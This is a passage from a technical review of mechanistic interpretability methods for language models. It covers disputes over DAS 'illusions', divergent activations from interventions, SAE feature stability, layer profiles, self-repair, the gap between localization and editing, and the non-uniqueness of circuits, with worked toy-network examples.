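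Transformer MLPs allow many such combinations. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect on later computation. These dimensions form the null space of the MLP's output matrix, and the remaining dimensions form its row space.

Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that records whether the repeated name comes first or second in sentences like the one about John and Mary. They trained DAS on the MLP in layer 8 (counting from 0) and on the residual stream after that layer. Each patch was meant to make the model prefer the wrong name. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names, and how often the model then gave the wrong name. A reduction above 100% means that, on average, the model came to prefer the wrong name.

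| What the patch replaces | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Row-space part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Part of that direction that name-copying heads can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

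In the residual stream, patching the whole vector gives roughly the same result as patching the single direction. In the MLP, patching the direction has a considerable effect, but removing its null-space part eliminates most of that effect, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction is an illusion and the residual-stream direction is real.

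Overfitting does not explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used new names, objects and templates. A subspace of 100 dimensions gave a similar result. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect does not depend on anything the MLP learned. They expect such directions in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

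They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even though patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. They also showed that ROME, a well-known method for editing facts, is nearly equivalent to intervening along such a direction in layers 20 to 35. This explains an earlier finding by Peter Hase and others that editing a fact can work in a layer that does not seem to store it.

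### The reply and what remains in dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a faithful description of a variable may well include such directions.

They support this by applying the row-space test to the third neuron of the small network. Its direction splits into a part in the row space and a part in the null space:

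(0, 0, 1) = (0, 0.4, 0.2) + (0, −0.4, 0.8)

Patching with only the first part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the neuron that Makelov and colleagues say carries the signal.

However, the figure of 1.8 comes from leaving the row-space part at its reduced length. Scaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives 5. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that scaling would make the apparent illusion larger, which is wrong for the output of this patch. The scaled test still doesn't help Makelov and colleagues, because it also gives 5 for the direction (1, 1, 0). Without scaling, (1, 1, 0) gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the third neuron's 1.8. The output is a single number, so the row space has only one dimension and the scaled test cannot distinguish the two directions. An MLP that writes 768 numbers does not have this problem, so the calculation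 is weak evidence about GPT-2.

A second argument concerns the choice of coordinates. If we rotate the first two axes by 45 degrees, the hidden state becomes (0.71x, −0.71x, x) and the readout becomes (1.41, 1.41, 1). The network now computes x − x + x. The direction (1, 1, 0) is now the first coordinate, which carries the input just as the third does, and the second coordinate cancels the first's contribution to the output. Both descriptions are correct, and patching the direction has the same effect in both.

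Makelov and colleagues had already accepted this for the small network, but they reply that doing the same in a real transformer would require mixing MLP activations with residual stream activations, which seem to have different functions. They also think it unlikely that every MLP between two communicating components contains strong signals that happen to cancel.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the experimental evidence. They interpret a flip rate of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right and their earlier work with DAS on another model reached an IIA of around 85%. They also point out that a large percentage reduction in logit difference can mean little. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. This is a fair warning, but GPT-2 was not close to a tie on this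 task. Its average logit difference was about 3.5, so a reduction of 46.7% is roughly 1.6.

Their own results also show that low IIA is weak evidence against a component. Each attention head in layer 8 had an IIA of 0% when tested alone. Yet leaving head 6 or head 10 out of the combined set of heads reduced its score more than leaving out any other, and earlier work had identified both heads as important. Together these two reached less than 20%, while the output of the whole attention layer reached 48%. Better evidence against the MLP is that patching all of it did not move the answer in the right direction.

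Wu and colleagues object that, in the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. The matching algorithm is then "return the source's answer", and the direction would probably not work for other facts. This would be a serious flaw in a claim about where the model stores facts, but Makelov and colleagues were trying to show how such a claim can be wrong.

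The two groups obtained similar results. In the reply, the DAS direction reached an IIA of 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They disagree about whether a direction belongs to the mechanism if its effect normally cancels out. Either way, the patch gives some control over the output. But anyone who claims that the MLP normally passes on the position of the name has to explain why patching the whole MLP does not have the same effect.

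### States that no input produces

No input to the small network produces the hidden state (3, 2, 1). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* examines how common such divergent states are and when they matter.

Swapping coordinates between natural activations can easily create activations outside the natural set. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. The paper proves that, for any convex set of natural activations, repeated swaps of this kind will eventually leave the set unless it is a box aligned with the axes.

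The paper also measured how far three methods moved language model activations from natural ones: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and swapping subspaces found by a version of DAS. It used earth mover's distance, the average distance one set of points has to move to match another. All three produced activations further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. These distances do not show what share of the individual states were unnatural, or whether the conclusions drawn from them were wrong.

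Divergence is harmless to many claims if it doesn't change what later layers compute. In the small network, patching the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5), which is also unnatural, because an input of 5 would produce (5, 0, 5). The two differ only in the first neuron, which has no effect on the output. Divergence can also be harmless if later layers use only the sign of a value. Changing such a value from 3 to 1 may create a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same.

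Whether divergence is harmless also depends on the claim. The state (3, 2, 1) differs from (5, 0, 5) by (−2, 2, −4), and the readout of this difference is 2 × 2 − 4 = 0, so this divergence is harmless too for a claim about the output alone. It matters for a claim about the route to that output, because the second and third neurons now contribute 4 and 1 instead of 0 and 5.

A more serious problem arises when the intervention activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs. The paper constructs a classifier in which three ReLU neurons read four numbers, and a positive total means class A:

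n₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

n₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

n₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The natural states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The first A state activates n₁ and the second activates n₂. The B states activate nothing, and n₃ is inactive for all four states.

The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and a total of 0.5, so the classifier answers A. All of that total comes from n₃, which plays no part in any natural decision. Adding the same vector to the second B state activates n₁ instead. Someone who looked only at the answers would count both interventions as successes.

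Hidden pathways can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. An extended version of the classifier has a third class, C, and an extra input from the context. The altered first B state leads to answer A when the extra input is below 0.75 and to C when it is above 0.75, although natural states never lead to C when the extra input is below 1. Tests that keep the extra input below 0.75 would miss the switch to C, and nobody can test every context.

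### Keeping interventions close to natural states

The proposed correction adds a penalty to the training of the alignment map. For each swap, the researcher finds natural activations with the values that the algorithm's variables should have after the swap, and averages them to get a target h*. If ĥ is the activation that the swap produces, the penalty is:

½ ‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this penalty reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. A modified version measures the penalty only within the subspaces assigned to the variables. On artificial data with ten classes, training with this version alone reduced the earth mover's distance along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 with ordinary DAS to 0.007. IIA was above 0.99 for both. The resulting maps also transferred better to classes left out of training. Across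 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variance in IIA on these classes.

In the network with three neurons, the original penalty would help. The target is (5, 0, 5), and patching along (1, 0, 1) reaches it exactly. Patching the third neuron ends 4 units away, and patching along (1, 1, 0) ends 4.9 units away. The modified penalty would not help, because it measures only the component along the patched direction, which every patch sets to the source's value.

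A penalty that pulls swaps towards the average of natural states can also favour a state that fails the test. The two natural A states in the classifier average to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which has a total of 0, so the classifier does not assign it to class A. The paper acknowledges that reducing divergence can leave hidden pathways in place and that the modified version has worked only in simple settings. It also suggests checking which neurons become active after a patch, which would have exposed n₃ directly.

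### How stable SAE features are

A researcher who uses SAE features also has to ask whether a second SAE would have found the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features had a counterpart in the other SAE. SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features were less stable across starting weights than an older type that penalizes the total strength of the features.

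The features an SAE finds also depend on its size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some added information the smaller SAE had missed, while others could replace features it already had. When they trained another SAE on the feature directions, a feature for Einstein split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger SAEs therefore find more features, but not necessarily more basic ones.

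A 2025 position paper by Xiangchen Song and others reports a more hopeful result. With suitable design choices, matched features from different runs on language-model activations had an average similarity of 0.80. This is not directly comparable with the 30% figure, which is a share of matched features.

Causal effects could be more stable across SAEs than the features themselves. If one SAE has a single feature for Paris landmarks and another has separate features for the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, patching the single feature may have the same effect as patching both of the separate ones. But this is not guaranteed, even if both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly.

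The network with Y1 and Y2 shows why. The first SAE described above has separate features for the values of Y1 and Y2, so two features are active on every input. A second SAE could have one feature for each combination of values, with directions (2, 0), (0, 2), (0, −2) and (−2, 0). It would reconstruct the activations equally well with only one active feature, so training for sparsity would favour it. Suppose Y1 is True and Y2 is False in the base, while Y1 is False and Y2 is True in the source. Copying Y2 from the source should give (2, 0), because both variables are then True. With the second SAE, copying any set of features from the source can give only (0, 2), (0, 0) or (0, −2), so no mask can succeed.

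Poor scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) may reflect how a particular SAE divided up the activations, and another training run could give a different score. MIB used existing SAEs, so its results do not measure this variation. To measure it, a researcher could train several SAEs with different seeds and sizes, fit a mask on each to select the features for the same variable, and compare the model's outputs on the same swaps. If the outputs agree while the features differ, the causal claim does not depend on which SAE the researcher used.

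## Moving the intervention to another layer

A researcher who has chosen a unit can test the same claim at earlier or later layers. A network computes a variable at some point, carries it for a while and then uses it, so the effect of a patch should vary by layer. The claim predicts a layer profile, which is the pattern of effects as the patch moves through the layers.

### The profile a mechanism predicts

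Suppose the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt is "The Willis Tower is in", to which the right answer is Chicago. The claim is that middle layers identify the landmark at the token "Tower", and that later attention heads copy its identity to the last token, where the model predicts the city. An idealized profile of normalised effects for patches of the residual stream would be:

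| Where the stream is patched | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tower" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Last token | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All positions | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A patch at "Tower" has no effect before the first layer, because both prompts have the same token there. It has no effect in the late layers, because the heads have already read that position. In real models, the effect changes more gradually from layer to layer, since the copying may be spread over several layers.

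The profile also depends on which unit is patched. The residual stream carries the outputs of earlier layers, so patching it can have an effect at many layers, while patching one MLP's output changes only what that MLP adds. The same mechanism can therefore produce a narrow peak for MLPs and a long plateau for the stream.

In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) measured such profiles in three small models: GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion. They fine-tuned the models to answer "True", "False" or "Unknown" to questions about short texts, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then replaced the activations of one part of a text with those from another text and measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at each layer.

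When the first sentence was replaced without its period, IIA started high and then fell sharply in later layers. When only the period was replaced, IIA in DeepSeek was just above 20% until it jumped to about 60% at layer 4, then fell back to 20%. In GPT-2 it also peaked at layer 4. In both models, the sentence lost its effect at the layer where the period's effect peaked, which suggests that the model gathers the sentence's content at the period. Replacing the period had little effect in Gemma.

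The same study compared two kinds of rule. In conditional rules such as "If Dave is nice then he is happy", replacing "happy" gave an IIA of around 50% in GPT-2's first layer and around 5% by layer 6. In universal rules such as "All blue things are nice", replacing "nice" never gave less than about 40% in any model, and IIA stayed flat across layers in DeepSeek and Gemma. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the models return to the predicate at every layer, though they call their interpretations speculative.

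A simpler possible explanation for a flat profile is that the patch has no effect at any layer. If the model gives its answer at the last token, for example, a patch at an earlier token after the last layer cannot change that answer, because no attention head remains to move the information. When a patch has no effect, IIA counts only the cases in which the model's ordinary answer happens to be the expected one, so it would be the same at every layer, possibly 40%. Measuring how often the model gives the expected answer without a patch would show how much of the 40% is coincidence.

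### Replacing the whole state

The bottom row of the table is 1 at every layer, regardless of the mechanism. Let H(x) be the residual stream at all positions after some layer, and let F be everything the network does afterwards, so the output for an input x is F(H(x)). Replacing the whole state with the one from a source input x′ gives F(H(x′)), which is the output for x′. This is true even of an untrained network, so agreement between 32 layers on this test is not evidence for any claim about what the layers do.

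Some patches at a single position are just as trivial. Restoring every differing token before the first layer restores the clean prompt, and restoring the last token after the last layer restores the clean output. Between these two points, a patch limited to some positions or to a subspace can fail, so its success is informative.

Replacing the whole state is informative if the new state comes from a different layer of the same run. Chauhan and colleagues did this for every pair of layers and measured the change in the correct answer's logit. If the state after layer 4 replaces the state after layer 8, the network skips layers 5 to 8. In the opposite swap, it runs layers 5 to 8 twice. A harmless swap therefore shows that the network can still do this task when those layers are skipped or repeated, but the layers may still compute different things.

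Swaps did more damage on conditional rules than on universal ones, and Chauhan and colleagues speculate that conditional rules are harder for the models. The middle layers of GPT-2 and Gemma were the least exchangeable, while DeepSeek's layers became more exchangeable when the prompts contained rules. Chauhan and colleagues present these results as heatmaps, so it is hard to judge how large the differences are. They also cite a study by Qi Sun and others in which swapping middle layers did little harm on general tasks but more on mathematics and logic.

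*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports a more targeted swap. In the task about John and Mary, some heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and "backup" heads in later layers do so if a researcher removes the first group. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the first group normally reads, the backup heads copied the name too. So both groups seem to respond to the same signal, in a form that later layers can still read.

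### Carrying a direction to another layer

Researchers often find a direction at one layer and want to use it at another. Copying the vector unchanged assumes that the layers in between do not respond to it. If someone makes a small change v to the stream just before a layer, the change after that layer is approximately:

v′ = v + Jv = (I + J)v

J is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the layer's contribution responds to small changes in its input. Copying v unchanged is correct only if Jv is zero.

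Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers wrote partly opposing vectors in five of seven model families, with an average cosine of about −0.2. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this. When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, so the second layer was responding to the first.

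To find out which directions the next layer opposes, they averaged J with its transpose and computed the eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of −1 means the layer cancels a change along that direction, and an eigenvalue of 0.5 means it increases the change by 50%. Two steering vectors of length 1 could therefore have lengths of 0 and 1.5 along their original directions one layer later. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, the eigenvalues for the strongest directions in the first layer's contribution clustered near −1 and 0.5. These fifty directions account for only a little over 15% of the contribution's variance, so most of it may behave differently.

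Averaging J with its transpose also hides rotations. Suppose J turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and (0, 1) into (−1, 0). The average is zero, as if the layer did nothing, but the layer adds (0, 1) to a change of (1, 0). The result is (1, 1), which is 45 degrees away from the original change and 1.41 times as long. Carrying a direction forward therefore requires J itself.

There are three main ways to carry a direction, and each can go wrong differently:

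- A fitted map predicts the later layer's activations from the earlier layer's over many texts. It can span many layers, but it learns correlations. If most texts about Paris are in French, it may mix the language into the landmark direction.
- The Jacobian describes how the network itself responds, but only to small changes and on one input. The Jacobian for a single token also leaves out whatever attention heads carry to other tokens.
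- Re-estimation repeats the original procedure at the new layer, for instance by subtracting the average activation for the Willis Tower from the one for the Eiffel Tower. It suits the new layer, but it may find another variable, such as the city.

A linear probe transforms differently from a displacement, as it does under a change of coordinates. If v becomes (I + J)v, a probe w must become (I + J)⁻ᵀw to give the same reading. If the layer completely cancels a direction, this inverse does not exist, and no probe can recover a change along that direction from that position.

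The strength of the intervention needs a common unit as well. Tuning it at each layer until the output changes by the same amount would make the layers agree automatically. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure strength by the natural difference between two matched prompts, x and x′:

a(λ) = ½(1 + λ)a(x) + ½(1 − λ)a(x′)

A dose of λ = 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 puts it halfway between its values on the two prompts, and −1 gives it the other prompt's value. If a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one, setting it to zero is a dose of −2, well past the false statement's value.

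Patrawala and colleagues suggest that opposition from the next layer explains why steering can require extreme strengths, up to ten times a feature's largest natural value in one earlier study. In their experiments, the opposition began to weaken once they more than doubled a layer's contribution. They propose steering along directions that the next layer does not oppose, but have not tested this.

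### Self-repair

A total effect also depends on how later layers respond to the intervention. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference directly. When a researcher removes it, a later part of the network adds 1.4, so the total loss is only 0.6. The later part may be a backup that does nothing until the head is gone. But it may also be a suppressor that always subtracts 1.4 in response to the head and stops when the head is gone. The changes in the logit difference would be:

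| Experiment | With a backup | With a suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the head | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Remove the later part | 0 | +1.4 |
| Remove both | −2 | −0.6 |

Removing the head alone cannot distinguish the two cases. In both, removing it while holding the later part at its clean value causes a drop of 2, which is the direct effect.

McGrath and colleagues saw both kinds of response when they ablated layers of their 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. Some later attention layers contributed more after an earlier one was ablated, and late MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost logit, the same share as in the example. The size of the direct effect predicted the response best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance and almost all of the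 response came from MLPs. Earlier researchers had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without dropout.

Self-repair, in which later layers compensate for an ablated one, can distort a layer profile. Ablating early attention layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while ablating the last layers had almost only direct effects because few layers followed them. A low total effect in the middle of the network may therefore reflect this compensation, even if the ablated layer contributes a lot to the output.

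Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for single heads on ordinary text in several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and removing a head sometimes even improved the prediction. Some of the repair came from the final normalization step, which divides the stream by a scale S. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the new scale S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

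change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

For example, if a logit is 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so the 2% change of scale offsets 0.19 of the 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but regard the figure as a rough indication.

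Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) separate these sources exactly in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They removed the ten heads of GPT-2 XL that contributed most to retrieving the right name in sentences like the one about John and Mary, and the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the right name and now did so less, 0.51 came from the net response of all other heads and MLPs, and 0.14 came from normalization. The 0.51 may still include changes in suppression by components that the researchers had not classed as suppressors.

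Heads with the same direct effect can also have very different total effects in different models. Gupta and colleagues estimated by interpolation that removing heads that contributed 0.5 logits directly would raise the logit difference by about 0.05 in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and lower it by about 0.38 in one with 12 billion. Someone who looked only at total effects would conclude that these heads mattered only in the large model.

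Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation. In their view, a later unit opposes the signal all the time, and removing the signal merely releases that opposition. They tested this on true and false statements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each later unit they fitted a line:

contribution = b + γλ

λ is the dose applied to the one or two neurons that carry most of the verdict, and a unit with a negative γ works against them. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted two others well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

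A backup unit and a suppressor can both respond linearly, so a straight line does not by itself establish constant opposition. If the responses in the example are linear, the backup follows 1.4 − 1.4λ and the suppressor follows −1.4λ. The slopes are the same, but in the clean run, where λ is 1, the backup contributes 0 and the suppressor −1.4. Ahmad and colleagues found some units that opposed the verdict in the clean run and others that were inert there. They had selected the units for their links to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportions may not hold for other units. Normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate suggests, though the two figures are shares of different quantities.

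### When a part counts as necessary

A head can be responsible for the whole behaviour in the intact network without being necessary for it, if a backup takes over when the head is removed. Anyone who claims that a head is necessary therefore has to state whether they mean its direct or its total effect. Removing several parts together tests whether they replace one another, but the compute required grows quickly, because a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs.

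Rushing and Nanda think that searches for circuits often work despite this problem. A search only has to decide whether each component belongs to the circuit, and a few components usually matter so much more than the rest that partial repair does not hide them. The search is less reliable for borderline components and for narrow tasks on which repair is complete.

Testing sufficiency as well as necessity helps, but the two results can be hard to reconcile. Chauhan and colleagues zeroed the activations of periods and question marks, then zeroed those of all other tokens instead. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's. At layer 4 of GPT-2, accuracy was high when only the question mark was kept, but low when only the periods were zeroed, even though the question mark was still there. Chauhan and colleagues suggest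 that the other tokens dilute the question mark's effect. The result may also be a side effect of zero ablation.

### Where to find a fact and where to edit it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the layer that stores a fact is the best place to change it, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They located each fact with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's embedding, restores the MLP outputs at one token in a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. They then used ROME to edit the weights of one MLP so that the model would give a chosen false answer.

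The tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variance in editing success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13.

Part of this result may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The failure at the last layer fits the layer profile, because ROME works mainly through the subject's last token and no attention head follows the final MLP to carry the edit to later tokens. But they also tried three other editing methods and several other editing goals, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. The relation was strongest when the editing task, like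 tracing, started from a noisy subject and aimed to restore the right answer.

Their explanation is that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to, so an edit to a layer that does not store it can still override the information the model has gathered. They do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Finding where a representation carries the fact in an ordinary run is a different task from finding where a change of weights can alter the answer. Makelov and colleagues later gave the more specific explanation described above, that ROME works along directions the MLP does not normally use.

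Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, extended the problem from facts to truthfulness. They started from a method that picks the 16 heads, out of 1,024 in a 7-billion-parameter model, whose probes best separate true answers from false ones. Steering those heads with a simple difference of averages made the model's answers more truthful than steering random heads did, which looked like good evidence for the location. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, the random sets often did as well as the chosen ones. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five allowed an edit as effective as fine-tuning across all heads, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

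The result covers one model and one behaviour, and the chosen heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions. The trained edits also learned from examples of truthful answers, so a head may have served only as a place to write into the residual stream, regardless of what it normally carries. The simple edits had their own bias, since they used the same activation statistics that had selected the heads. A researcher should therefore train edits equally well at randomly chosen places and compare the results before taking a successful edit as evidence of where a mechanism is located.

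## When different circuits carry out the same computation

Many mechanistic claims concern a whole circuit, a subgraph of a network's components and connections that reproduces a behaviour when the researcher ablates everything else. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs, and an edge between two nodes stands for what the later one reads of the earlier one's output. Two searches in the same network often return different sets of edges. To decide whether they have found two mechanisms, a researcher has to say what should be the same: the parts, the effects on the output, or the intermediate variables. Each can hold without the other two, as small networks with inputs a and b that are 0 or 1 show:

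- Same parts: a neuron computes ReLU(a + b + c − 1), where c is 0 or 1 depending on the context. If c is 0, the neuron is active only when a and b are both 1. If c is 1, it is active when either of them is 1. The same neuron with the same connections is an AND gate in one context and an OR gate in the other.
- Same output: exclusive or (XOR) is 1 if exactly one input is 1. One circuit computes "a or b" and "a and b" and subtracts the second from the first. Another computes "a and not b" and "b and not a" and adds them. Their outputs always agree, but they have no intermediate variable in common.
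- Same intermediate variables: two separate pairs of neurons both compute "a or b" and "a and b". A later neuron subtracts the values of one pair, which gives XOR. Another adds the values of the other pair, which gives the number of inputs that are 1.

The difference between output and intermediate variables also matters in a real model. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* describes a version of GPT-2 Small that adds three numbers, X + Y + Z, without error. The researchers used distributed alignment search to search each of its 12 layers for possible intermediate variables. They found X, Y and Z as separate numbers up to layer 4. At layer 11 they found only the full sum. Between those layers, X + Y fitted better than X + Z or Y + Z, but none of the three fitted completely.

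The full sum had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1 at every layer, even where the model had not added anything yet. If an algorithm's only variable is the final answer, a swap should produce the source's answer. Replacing all three numbers with the source's numbers also produces that answer, so the score does not show when the addition happens. For the middle layers, the paper matches different inputs to different algorithms and leaves some inputs unexplained. The researcher then has to report both how many inputs the combination explains and how accurately it explains them.

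### Counting explanations in small networks

In a very small network, researchers can test every possible circuit. The experiments in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* begin with a perceptron that has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR perfectly. The researchers ran each subnetwork without the other neurons and connections and found 85 that made no errors.

They then tried to interpret every neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.9 when only one is 1, and 1.7 when both are 1. The neuron is an OR gate if activations above 0.5 count as True, and an AND gate if the threshold is 1.3. The number of possible interpretations multiplies across layers, though the gates must be consistent with one another and with the activations. If six neurons each allowed three readings independently, a circuit would have 729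 interpretations. The 85 circuits had 535.8 interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total.

The researchers also searched in the other direction, from algorithms to neurons. They counted 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement, and tested two of them. Both matched the network with an IIA of 1. They found 159 perfect mappings between the two algorithms and the network, not counting those already covered by a more inclusive mapping. Each mapping assigns variables to groups of the network's own neurons, so having this many mappings is a separate problem from the one raised by the theorem that a sufficiently flexible map can align almost anything.

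As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations and mappings, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Those layers were only three neurons wide, so even this example is very different from a language model.

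The paper treats the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, which is too strict. A network can compute "a or b" in two neurons, and a claim about either one is then true unless it rules out a role for the other. A network with enough neurons can also run both of the XOR circuits above. Two explanations do conflict if they give the same neuron different roles, and further interventions may show which one is right. For example, if the later layers respond to an activation of 0.9 as they do to 1.7, they use the neuron as an OR gate.

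Whether an explanation has to be unique depends on its purpose. The paper considers a pragmatic view on which any explanation is acceptable if it can be used to predict and control the network's behaviour. For those who want a single explanation, the obvious rule is to choose the simplest, but more than one remained under that rule in these experiments. A stricter rule would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving any component out. The paper also mentions that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different entities but make identical predictions. Any of the 159 mappings is enough to change the XOR network's output, but predicting what happens after a neuron is deleted requires knowing about the copies.

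### Copying common and rare words

Exhaustive search is impossible in a language model, so researchers use methods that find one circuit at a time. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the result depends on the words in the prompts. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again, so the correct next word is the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition mixed all four bands in proportion to how often the words occur in the training data.

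Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits with ACDC, which goes through a network's edges and removes each one whose ablation changes the output by less than a fixed threshold. They ran three searches for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. The average share of a model's edges in a circuit ranged from 3% to 31% across the models. When they ablated only the circuit, accuracy fell to zero in 69 cases and to less than 0.5% in the other six. This is evidence against a complete second route elsewhere in the network.

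The similarity of two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges that occur in either. For example, two circuits of 100 edges with 54 in common have a similarity of 54/146, or 0.37. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.366 for circuits from different bands and 0.385 for circuits from the same band. This difference was reliable but small compared with the variation between repeated searches. Only 21–27% of the edges from a given band appeared in all three searches, yet each circuit was about as accurate on the words used for another search as on the words used to find it.

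The circuits also worked on other bands. In the largest model, they gave the right answer 88% of the time on their own band and 86% of the time on the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, because the circuits look specialized but do not behave that way. Performance on other bands also depended on direction, which the averages don't show. Circuits found with rarer words reached 92.1% on more common ones, but those found with more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The circuits for rare words were slightly larger, which may explain the difference.

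They also report that edges found in only one band improve accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own. But in every model, the gain on a circuit's own band equals the difference in accuracy between the complete circuit and the edges common to all five conditions. This suggests that the calculation added all of the circuit's remaining edges, including those shared by two, three or four conditions. If so, the figure is evidence that whole circuits transfer, which is still the main point, but not that the edges unique to one band do.

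How much the circuits share depends on how strictly a researcher defines sharing. In the largest model, the edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Those found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% in every model except the smallest, which could not do the task well. Interchangeable edges would produce this pattern. If either of two edges is enough and each search keeps one of them at random, the probability that all five searches keep the same edge is only 1/16. But at least three of the five must keep the same edge, so the edges found in at least three searches still include a working route.

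### Whether the circuits use the same variables

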